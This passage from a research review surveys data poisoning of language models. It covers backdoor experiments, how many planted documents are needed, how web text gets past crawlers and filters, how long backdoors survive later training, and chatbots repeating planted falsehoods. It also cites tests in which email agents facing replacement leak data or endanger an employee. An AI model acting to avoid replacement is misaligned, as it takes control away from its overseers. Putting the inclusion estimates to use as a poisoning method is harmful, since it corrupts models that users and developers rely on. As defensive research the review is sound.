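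Li and colleagues then tested models as email agents that discover their company may replace them and could prevent it by leaking data or endangering an employee. Training on both documents and example conversations lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. The researchers also varied the number of conversations but kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The documents helped most when there were few conversations. With enough conversations that included reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents.

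In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind adapted this method to give Gemini 3 Flash several positive traits. They wrote blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers in which Gemini has these traits, then fine-tuned the model on chats that demonstrate them. The chats improved its scores on all four safety tests, and the documents improved most of those scores, often adding to the gain from the chats. The researchers didn't report how many documents they used.

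For weeks, their early documents produced no benefit and often made the model less capable. The first models could list the traits when asked about good values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Nutter and colleagues' animal-welfare documents left a similar gap between knowledge and behavior.

A small number of contrary examples can undo the effect of many documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning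 examples with ones that favored the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%. The resulting model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

In the same setting, documents that only described a rule worked less well than documents that included worked examples of it. These results come from simple tasks, mostly with one run per condition. Someone who publishes on the open web can supply descriptions and even examples, but can't control the fine-tuning that follows.

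### How much text these studies used

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, totaling about 420,000 tokens, to install a backdoor. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, about 800 times as many as the backdoor took, and about 900 times as many documents. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs used 5.5 billion tokens, about 13,000 times as many as the backdoor took, and about 30,000 times as many documents.

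| Experiment | Tokens about the disposition | Multiple of 420,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, animal welfare | about 3 to 5 million | 7 to 12 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, first set of stories | 14 million | 33 |
| Li and colleagues, test with varying fine-tuning data | 41 million | 98 |
| Hu, Wright and colleagues, point by which most of the change had occurred | 59 million | 140 |
| Baines and colleagues, main test | 190 million | 450 |
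| OpenAI | 340 million | 800 |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | 500 million | 1,200 |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 13,000 |

Most of the disposition studies, like most SDF experiments, used a generous amount of text. For example, *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a collection of models with hidden behaviors, reports 40,000 documents for each behavior. The ratios above therefore don't mean that a disposition is 800 or 13,000 times harder to implant than a backdoor.

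There are signs that much less text would have been enough. Hu, Wright and colleagues saw changes at their first checkpoint, after about 15 million tokens. Tice and colleagues' models usually reached their final rates fairly early in midtraining. Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that larger amounts strengthened the disposition only slightly. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, didn't respond to any amount they tried. *Social Priors* (2026), which tested how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, also compared several amounts but makes no claim about a general minimum.

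Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the fewest documents, 2,500 to 3,000. Their model scored 77% on the compassion test, while a model trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs about animals scored 40%. This comparison is uneven because the documents contained far more text. In a fairer comparison, a model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 56% and one trained on documents about urban density scored 45%. The first model's lead over the one trained on question-and-answer pairs also shrank quickly with further training, and after 5,000 unrelated fine-tuning examples those two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%.

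That experiment used close to the 1 to 5 million tokens that Slocum and colleagues needed to instill a plausible false belief in a model. The similarity could be a coincidence, and neither count applies directly to documents scattered across the web.

It is also unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to shift dispositions, which Tice and colleagues list as an open question. Their results show that timing and concentration can matter more than quantity. In the base models, 500 million tokens near the end of training had a larger effect than 5.5 billion spread throughout, whether the documents were positive or negative.

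## From a web page to a released model

The experiments described so far put their documents directly into the training data, which someone publishing on the web can't do. A crawler has to find the page, software has to extract its text, and several filters have to keep it. The chance that published text reaches the final training set is its *inclusion probability*. If this probability is p, a writer who wants n planted documents in the training set has to publish about n/p of them. Whatever the model learns from them then has to last through the rest of its training.

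### Wikipedia and image collections

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could alter datasets that developers already use. One weak point was image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images afresh, and by then some of the addresses have lapsed and are for sale. In each of the ten datasets they studied, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. The researchers bought a few lapsed addresses, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

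The other weak point was Wikipedia, which developers usually copy from periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that gets into a snapshot stays there permanently. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves and expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

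Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models, so Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone. For Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04% of the pretraining tokens. If an attacker could reach 6.5% of that material, they would control 0.0026% of the corpus. That is still about 140 million of its 5.5 trillion tokens, over 300 times what Souly and colleagues used for the gibberish backdoor. Wikipedia's smaller share therefore makes little difference to an attack that needs a fixed number of documents, though it would greatly limit one that needs a fixed percentage of the data.

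Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all the datasets and proposed remedies. The maintainer of an image collection can publish a digital fingerprint of each image so users can reject any file that has changed. Six datasets now do this. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the fingerprint. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original fingerprints. Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a short-lived edit. Holding each snapshot back for a day would give editors time to catch about 90% of bad edits.

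### Comments on other people's websites

These remedies don't work for the web at large. Most open training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted editors to catch a bad change, and that a legitimate page can change completely between crawls.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of text that strangers add to such pages in comment sections. They multiplied three probabilities:

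P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They also took archived pages, replaced real comments with short planted texts, and processed the pages with tools used to prepare Olmo 3's data. Extraction, which reduces a page to plain text, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then kept 5.5% of the pages.

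The product is about 0.0013, or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, the writer would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

| Step | Share that passes | Left of 190,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes general rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
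| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

So the writer would try 190,000 pages and post about 6,500 comments. Automated software could easily do this, as Graf and colleagues say, but the estimate understates the work because the 3.4% includes every page with comments, even those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account. If the writer could use only those, they would have to try about 840,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some of the comments.

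Combining this estimate with the 250 documents from the Souly experiment is also a problem, because the planted comments were far shorter than the backdoor documents. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments hold about 12,500 tokens, which is 3% of the text in the backdoor experiment. Hu and colleagues used about 40 times as much text as those 250 comments hold, and their agent ran the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, although that backdoor was harder to teach. If the number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents, the writer needs about 8,400 comments in the training set and has to try more than 6 million pages.

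The planted comments were also fluent questions and answers about brands. Graf and colleagues didn't measure how often these filters keep pages containing gibberish. Zhang and colleagues thought filters for improbable text might catch such pages.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. Most of the loss therefore comes from the pages the comments appear on. This may be why rewording the planted comments with a language model, over several rounds of feedback, didn't significantly improve the pass rate.

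Automated advertising also lets outsiders put text on other people's pages, but this route failed. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, because the crawler stores a page before the advertisements load. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in full, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the remaining text came from advertisers.

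All these figures come from simulations, since posting on real websites could have harmed those sites' users. They also come from a single open set of filters. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and filters and rarely publish details, so the inclusion probability for their models could be several times higher or lower.

### Pages that the writer controls

A writer with a website can plant text on their own page instead of in someone else's comment section. The planted text can fill the whole page, which only has to attract a crawler and pass the filters.

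The open corpora give a rough idea of the odds that a crawled page ends up in the training mix. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion crawled documents for Olmo 3, and the general rules alone cut these to 38.7 billion, about 15%. The finished pretraining mix contained about 3.15 billion web pages, or one for every 80 documents crawled. At that average rate, a writer would need about 20,000 crawled documents to get 250 into the mix, roughly a tenth of the number the comment route requires.

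The true odds for a well-written page are probably much better than one in 80, because many of the crawled documents are spam, fragments, pages in other languages, or repeat visits to the same address. A page that stays online for years may also get several chances. But the average covers only pages that were crawled, and crawlers may well never visit a new site with few links to it.

Smaller corpora lose a similar share of their text. *FuLG* (2024), which describes a collection of Romanian web text, reports that removing exact duplicates cut the data by 37%, removing near-duplicates halved what was left, and quality rules halved it again, leaving about 16%. The final collection held 156 billion tokens, a small fraction of Olmo 3's, so a writer in a language like Romanian competes with far less text. Graf and colleagues warn that groups training models in such languages may be especially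 exposed.

### Duplicates and machine rewriting

Removing duplicates limits what a writer can gain by repetition. Slocum and colleagues found that training on the same 2,000 documents many times worked nearly as well as training on 40,000 different ones, at least for plausible claims. But they controlled the training, whereas developers who use web text try to keep only one copy of each page. *Dolma* (2024), on the corpus behind the first OLMo models, describes several steps for doing this. Checking for repeated web addresses led to a 53% cut. Another step removes documents with identical text, and a third marked 19.1% of the characters in the web pages for removal as parts of repeated paragraphs.

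In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicates made no difference. They compared whole documents, and the planted text was only a small part of each. Removing duplicate paragraphs, as in Dolma, would be a better defense against a message posted on thousands of pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled pages as cleaner prose. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed the filters, 257 to 310 for each of four kinds of attack. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

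| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Pages that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

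Rewriting is thus a much stronger defense against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters than against claims in ordinary prose. If a developer trained only on the rewritten pages, an attacker would have to publish about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive, but fewer than 400 documents that make a claim in ordinary prose. Rewriting therefore adds little to the number of documents needed to shift a model's beliefs or preferences. The test didn't include triggers made of ordinary text.

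### Fading during further training

After a model learns from planted documents, it keeps training on other text. Souly and colleagues measured how this affects the backdoor that switches Pythia from English to German. They trained the model until the backdoor worked nearly every time, then continued with clean text for at least 1,700 batches. The success rate fell slowly. In one set of runs, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points.

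Each Pythia batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 batches hold about 3.6 billion. One of Olmo 3's midtraining runs is 28 times as long, which is nearly five more doublings. After a run that long, a logarithmic decline might leave a weak backdoor or none at all, depending on how steep the decline is. The steepness varied with how the researchers had mixed the planted examples into the training data, and they tested only three mixtures, too few to find a pattern. One backdoor dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches.

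Documents from the web have an advantage over the planted batches in this test because they arrive throughout pretraining. The model trains on the last of them shortly before pretraining ends, and each new document partly makes up for what the model has forgotten. The gibberish experiment also spread its documents throughout pretraining, and its backdoors were still strong at the end. Midtraining is the first long stretch without planted text, unless the developer draws on the same web pages again. Hu and colleagues name the effect of midtraining on pretraining backdoors as an open question.

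Clean fine-tuning can have a larger effect. Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many planted examples the model had seen.

Clean data doesn't always weaken a planted behavior, however. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on a few thousand lists of numbers, written by a second model that had been instructed to answer in German. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect. When the researchers mixed in clean lists, the first model learned to answer in German whenever the prompt contained one particular name. The second model had written the clean lists for users with other names, and perhaps this made it easier for the first model to learn that the name mattered. The experiment involved fine-tuning on very unusual data, so it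 is only weak evidence about web pages, but it does show that dilution isn't a dependable defense.

### What post-training removes

Zhang and colleagues put their models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, with data meant to make them helpful and safe. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was planted, three of the four behaviors survived. Given the trigger, the models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Under a hand-written attack, models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions than clean models did. The biased comparisons also persisted. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive in any useful form, because although the trigger often made the model's answers break down, they were no more harmful than a clean model's.

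A likely reason is that safety training includes the harmful requests that the fourth backdoor depends on and teaches the model the opposite response. It contains no examples of the gibberish trigger, so it doesn't correct that behavior. In an experiment consistent with this explanation, Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training that targets the planted behavior. The backdoor's success rate fell close to zero in Pythia after 2,000 such examples, and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100. A developer who doesn't know the planted behavior can't target it this well.

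Graf and colleagues found that preferences without a trigger were more fragile. After pretraining, they fine-tuned their models on chat and safety examples and measured each model's preference for the promoted brand again. In the largest model, with a planted share of 0.001%, the shift fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

| Parameters | Shift after fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | Part of the earlier shift | Shift after fine-tuning, 0.1% planted | Part of the earlier shift |
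|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 1.8 points | 60% | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 3.1 | 66% | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 4.2 | 65% | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 1.5 | 14% | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 | 21% | 2.6 | 14% |

In the two largest models, a hundred times as much planted text made no clear difference to the effect that remained after fine-tuning. Even that effect of 2 or 3 points is uncertain, because clean models of different sizes scored between 51.3% and 56.5% after the same fine-tuning. When the planted texts were plain prose without question and answer labels, the effect in the largest model disappeared.

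This may not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that biased comparisons persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They counted an effect as persistent if they could measure any difference from a clean model, and they had no comparable measurement from before post-training, so their biased comparisons may also have lost most of their strength. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the different findings, because Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million tokens on one comparison, while Zhang and colleagues used about a million on each of 100.

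Part of the drop that Graf and colleagues saw may also come from the test, which used a chat format for the fine-tuned models instead of the format of the planted texts. A model that had mainly memorized the wording of those texts would score worse in the chat format even if it had forgotten nothing. In that case, the base model's 11.2 points overstated its preference. The cause makes no difference to users of the finished chatbot, who use it only in the chat format.

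### Newer tests of persistence

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test, following a backdoor through every stage of an agent's training. In their 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1% planted text and an ordinary-text trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The rates had been low right after pretraining because the base model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent works. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so a test of the base model alone could have missed it.

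Hu and colleagues' larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of the brand preference. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rarely seen associations better through post-training. That may be true for a trigger that never appears in post-training but not for a general leaning that affects ordinary answers. Nobody has compared the two in the same models.

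Other results are less favorable to the attacker. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers used 2,500 planted examples to install a plain backdoor in coding agents. It worked every time at first, but fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples cut its success rate to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Some of it survived reinforcement learning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning with 2% planted examples worked more than 90% of the time until clean preference training deactivated it, though the same kind of training made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' agents. The backdoors in these two papers entered during fine-tuning, and one learned during pretraining may be harder to remove.

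How much of a disposition survives also depends on later training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, for example, erased most of the effect of OpenAI's documents about AI behavior. No single survival rate applies to the 250 documents, because a backdoor can survive almost intact if later training doesn't involve it, while a preference can lose most of its strength within one round of fine-tuning.

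### Filtering by source

A filter that catches a share r of the planted documents raises the number a writer has to publish from n/p to

n / (p · (1 − r))

If filters remove 90% of the pages, the 190,000 needed become 1.9 million, and at 99% they become 19 million. This is a real obstacle for someone who posts comments, but a smaller one for someone who can generate pages cheaply on their own sites. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything when a small, fixed number of documents is enough.

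Filters that look for unusual text can miss most planted examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 planted examples among 5,040 ordinary ones and tested several anomaly detection methods. Most versions of these methods found none of the planted examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every planted example with no false alarms, and it still missed the majority. The planted examples were answers on the right subject, with no odd wording to detect.

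Filtering by source avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the wording. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments from pages, or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Stripping comments would bring the inclusion probability for this route close to zero. It would probably remove little text, since only 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments, but it wouldn't affect pages that the writer owns. For those, a developer would have to prefer established sites, and Carlini and colleagues consider any list of trusted websites ad hoc at best. They also mention trusting only what appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to plant text much more widely, but the developer would also lose true information that only one site has published.

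Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating new user-submitted text as riskier. This could catch a sudden wave of comments on old pages, but they haven't tested it. Most new comments are legitimate, so the method's value depends on how many of them a developer is willing to discard.

### Testing the finished model

Someone who downloads an open model usually can't inspect its training data, and ordinary benchmarks are little help in detecting a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones after pretraining, and they almost never ran the harmful command without the trigger. *ToxScreen* found that some backdoored models deviated widely on truthfulness tests and were generally weak against attempts to bypass their safety training. Such side effects can warn of a backdoor, but a model without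 them may still have one.

Tools that search for the trigger itself do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce planted examples it has memorized, then looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that inserts insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method is meant for fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary with context. If the planted documents only taught the model a false claim or a preference, there is no trigger to find.

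Researchers are also trying to remove backdoors without finding them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether training a model to ignore known triggers also weakens unknown ones. Some of its test models belong to the Gaperon family, whose developers put language-switching triggers into the original pretraining data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had also proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors at known rates in large training runs and check which ones survive training. A developer who did this with several different numbers of documents could directly measure how many are needed to create a backdoor that persists in a commercial model after its filtering and post-training.

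For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend a defense that doesn't depend on finding the planted documents. The software around the model can run commands in an isolated environment, limit what they can access, and ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks can block a harmful command whatever caused the model to write it, but there is no similar step for stopping a false claim in a chatbot's answer.

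## Cases on the open web: learned in training or looked up when asked

Press reports often use "data poisoning" for any false claim that a chatbot picks up from the web, whether the model learned it in training or looked it up when asked. In most of the well-known cases, the evidence suggests that the chatbot looked the claim up, so the numbers of planted documents from training experiments don't apply. The best evidence of influence through training concerns state media, which publish far more than any prankster.

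### Telling the two routes apart

The most direct test is to ask the question again with web search switched off. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned the claim in training, although it may have made the answer up or taken it from a leading question.

A chatbot can't have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after its training data ends, but it could have either learned an older claim in training or looked it up when asked, because it can look up old pages too.

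The speed of a change can also help show whether a model learned a claim in training or looked it up. One writer spent 20 minutes on a web page with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the writer in first place. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other leading chatbots were repeating it. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes this account as an example of poisoned training data, but developers take months to train and release a model, so the chatbots must have looked the page up. A false answer that disappears within days also suggests that the chatbot looked it up, though the developer may have blocked the answer or switched to another model.

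A link in an answer shows that the chatbot's software found a page, but not that the answer depends on it. A model can also search the web without citing anything, so a missing link doesn't show that it answered from memory. The Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation sites, tested two models for its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

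Researchers can also test for learning directly if they have access to a base model. They give it the opening sentence of an article and see whether it continues the article almost word for word. A close match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models memorize only part of what they train on.

### An invented eye condition

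In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a disease to see whether chatbots would present it as real. They called it bixonimania and described it as sore eyes and discolored eyelids caused by blue light from screens. The first blog post about it appeared in mid-March. A preprint (a paper that has not been peer reviewed) followed on April 26, and a second on May 6.

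Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, counts two blog posts and two preprints in all about the invented disease. That the preprints were fake would have been obvious to anyone who read them. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers credited funding to the Galactic Triad and *Lord of the Rings*, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the starship Enterprise. At least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up.

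In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said that too much blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the condition, while others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she was targeting training data and wanted to trace a made-up term, bixonimania, from Common Crawl into the models. She expected the preprints to be filtered out and the blog posts to be too few to matter, so she was surprised that chatbots picked up both at once. Bixonimania was never their first suggestion. When she described only the symptoms, they suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations, and mentioned bixonimania only after she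 had ruled those out and said she spent long hours at a screen.

The timing of the first answers supports retrieval. At the end of April 2024, the oldest blog post was about six weeks old, the first preprint had been online for a few days, and the second didn't exist yet. A model already in use that month is very unlikely to have been trained on any of these texts. Copilot was also built around Bing's search engine, and since no other page used the word, a search for it could only return the team's own texts.

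The number of documents also suggests that the models looked the information up rather than learned it in training. In the experiments on ordinary facts, models needed a few hundred exposures to recall a new fact reliably, and the team published only four documents. Copies on other sites could have raised that number, but probably not by the end of April.

It is less certain whether later answers came from training or from search. Chatbots were still suggesting the condition in 2025, when newer models could have trained on text from the spring of 2024. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Osmanovic Thunström mentions a test with search switched off, which would have distinguished the two. After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. They may have been finding news stories about the hoax, or their developers may have intervened.

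The hoax also spread through people. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published that November in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. It cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as better established. She didn't measure this, but it is plausible whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or looked it up, because a journal article probably ranks higher in a search and is more likely to pass a training filter than a blog post.

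### False stories about politicians

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group had coordinated to post fake stories, according to *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. The group's name is r/poisonai in that entry but r/poison in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026), which reports that the group gained 46,000 followers within about eight months. The group's stated subject is data poisoning and the companies that collect web text for AI.

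The register leaves open whether the group had affected the model's training data or its input. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* adds that the answer cited Reddit and that the tool soon stopped repeating the story. Both details suggest that the group affected the input, so its one famous success doesn't show that it has changed any model's weights. Its posts may still end up in future training sets, but so will the many news articles about the hoax.

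This worked even though the web has an enormous amount of text about Trump. Before the hoax, hardly anyone had reason to write that he had *not* died of rabies, and a subject can have millions of pages without any that contradict a particular new falsehood.

Breaking news often leaves this kind of gap. On October 20, 2026, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. By the next morning, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They can only have looked it up, because less than a day had passed, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the models as having "absorbed" the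 claim. The pages that AI Overview cited for the accusation didn't mention it.

Some sellers seem to use Reddit in the same way. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a biohacking forum accuse peptide and hormone companies of covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the posts. The accusation concerns the companies' intent and doesn't establish how many answers they have changed, or whether the chatbots learned the posts in training or looked them up when asked.

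### The Pravda network and data voids

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) puts its size at about 182 domains across 74 countries. The sites have little obvious appeal to human readers, which is one reason many researchers think they are aimed at software. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named the practice "LLM grooming".

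In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Its definition of grooming covered both false claims that enter training data and those that search engines index and pass to chatbots.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that endorsed it. They proposed instead that chatbots cite Pravda because of *data voids*, subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns unreliable ones.

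To test the two explanations, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in April 2025. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that the press had already debunked, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four used such a link to support a falsehood. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to NewsGuard's questions or the ones about obscure details, and none were responses to questions about well-known claims, as the data void explanation predicts.

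Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, and Grok gave the other six. Gemini never linked to Pravda but supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Some of those errors could have come from training, other websites or invention, and counting links can't show which.

The study gives good evidence about when chatbots retrieve Pravda pages. Its main weakness as a test of grooming is its reliance on links, because a model that had learned a claim from those pages in training would have no link to cite. The sample is also small and entirely in English, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge.

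Both sides accept that gaps in online information, or data voids, matter. Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, argues in *AI and Data Voids* that propaganda exploits them. The sides disagree about how much of the problem to attribute to the propagandists. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids even if its operators aren't targeting them, so their intentions are hard to infer from where chatbots cite the network.

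GDI's October 2026 study looked only at data voids. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with live web search, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press hardly covers. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

These figures include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60% of answers and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the shares were 20% and 48%. As a share of all answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. Both rates are still far above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but their questions included well-covered subjects and GDI's did not. Neither study's results are an estimate of how often an ordinary user encounters such claims.

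One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media, citing the defense ministry, reported in July 2026 that it had, but GDI considers the claim false. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral variously denied the claim, repeated it with a warning, repeated it without comment and stated it as fact. The claim was only weeks old, so the models had almost certainly looked it up.

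GDI also blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. The number of answers in which those sites appeared fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim was similar in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to show a modest difference. If the result holds up, Claude may have found the same claims on other sites or accepted the question's premise.

Partisan websites that pose as local newspapers could fill similar gaps. A small town may have one real news source or none, so a chatbot that looks up the town's school board may find little besides the fake paper. The Pravda network does something comparable for whole countries, with sites such as Pravda Australia. None of these studies measured how often chatbots rely on fake local papers, so the risk is plausible but not yet documented.

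### Russian-language answers about an election

The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured*, suggests that a data void can exist in one language but not in another. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examined what AI assistants told voters about Latvia's parliamentary election of October 3, 2026. Over ten weeks before and after the vote, they put 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews, and analyzed 18,263 answers.

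They counted how many answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), from Propastop, an Estonian blog that monitors propaganda, also gives their figures for sources that such a state owns outright.

| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Cited a source that a hostile state owns |
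|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

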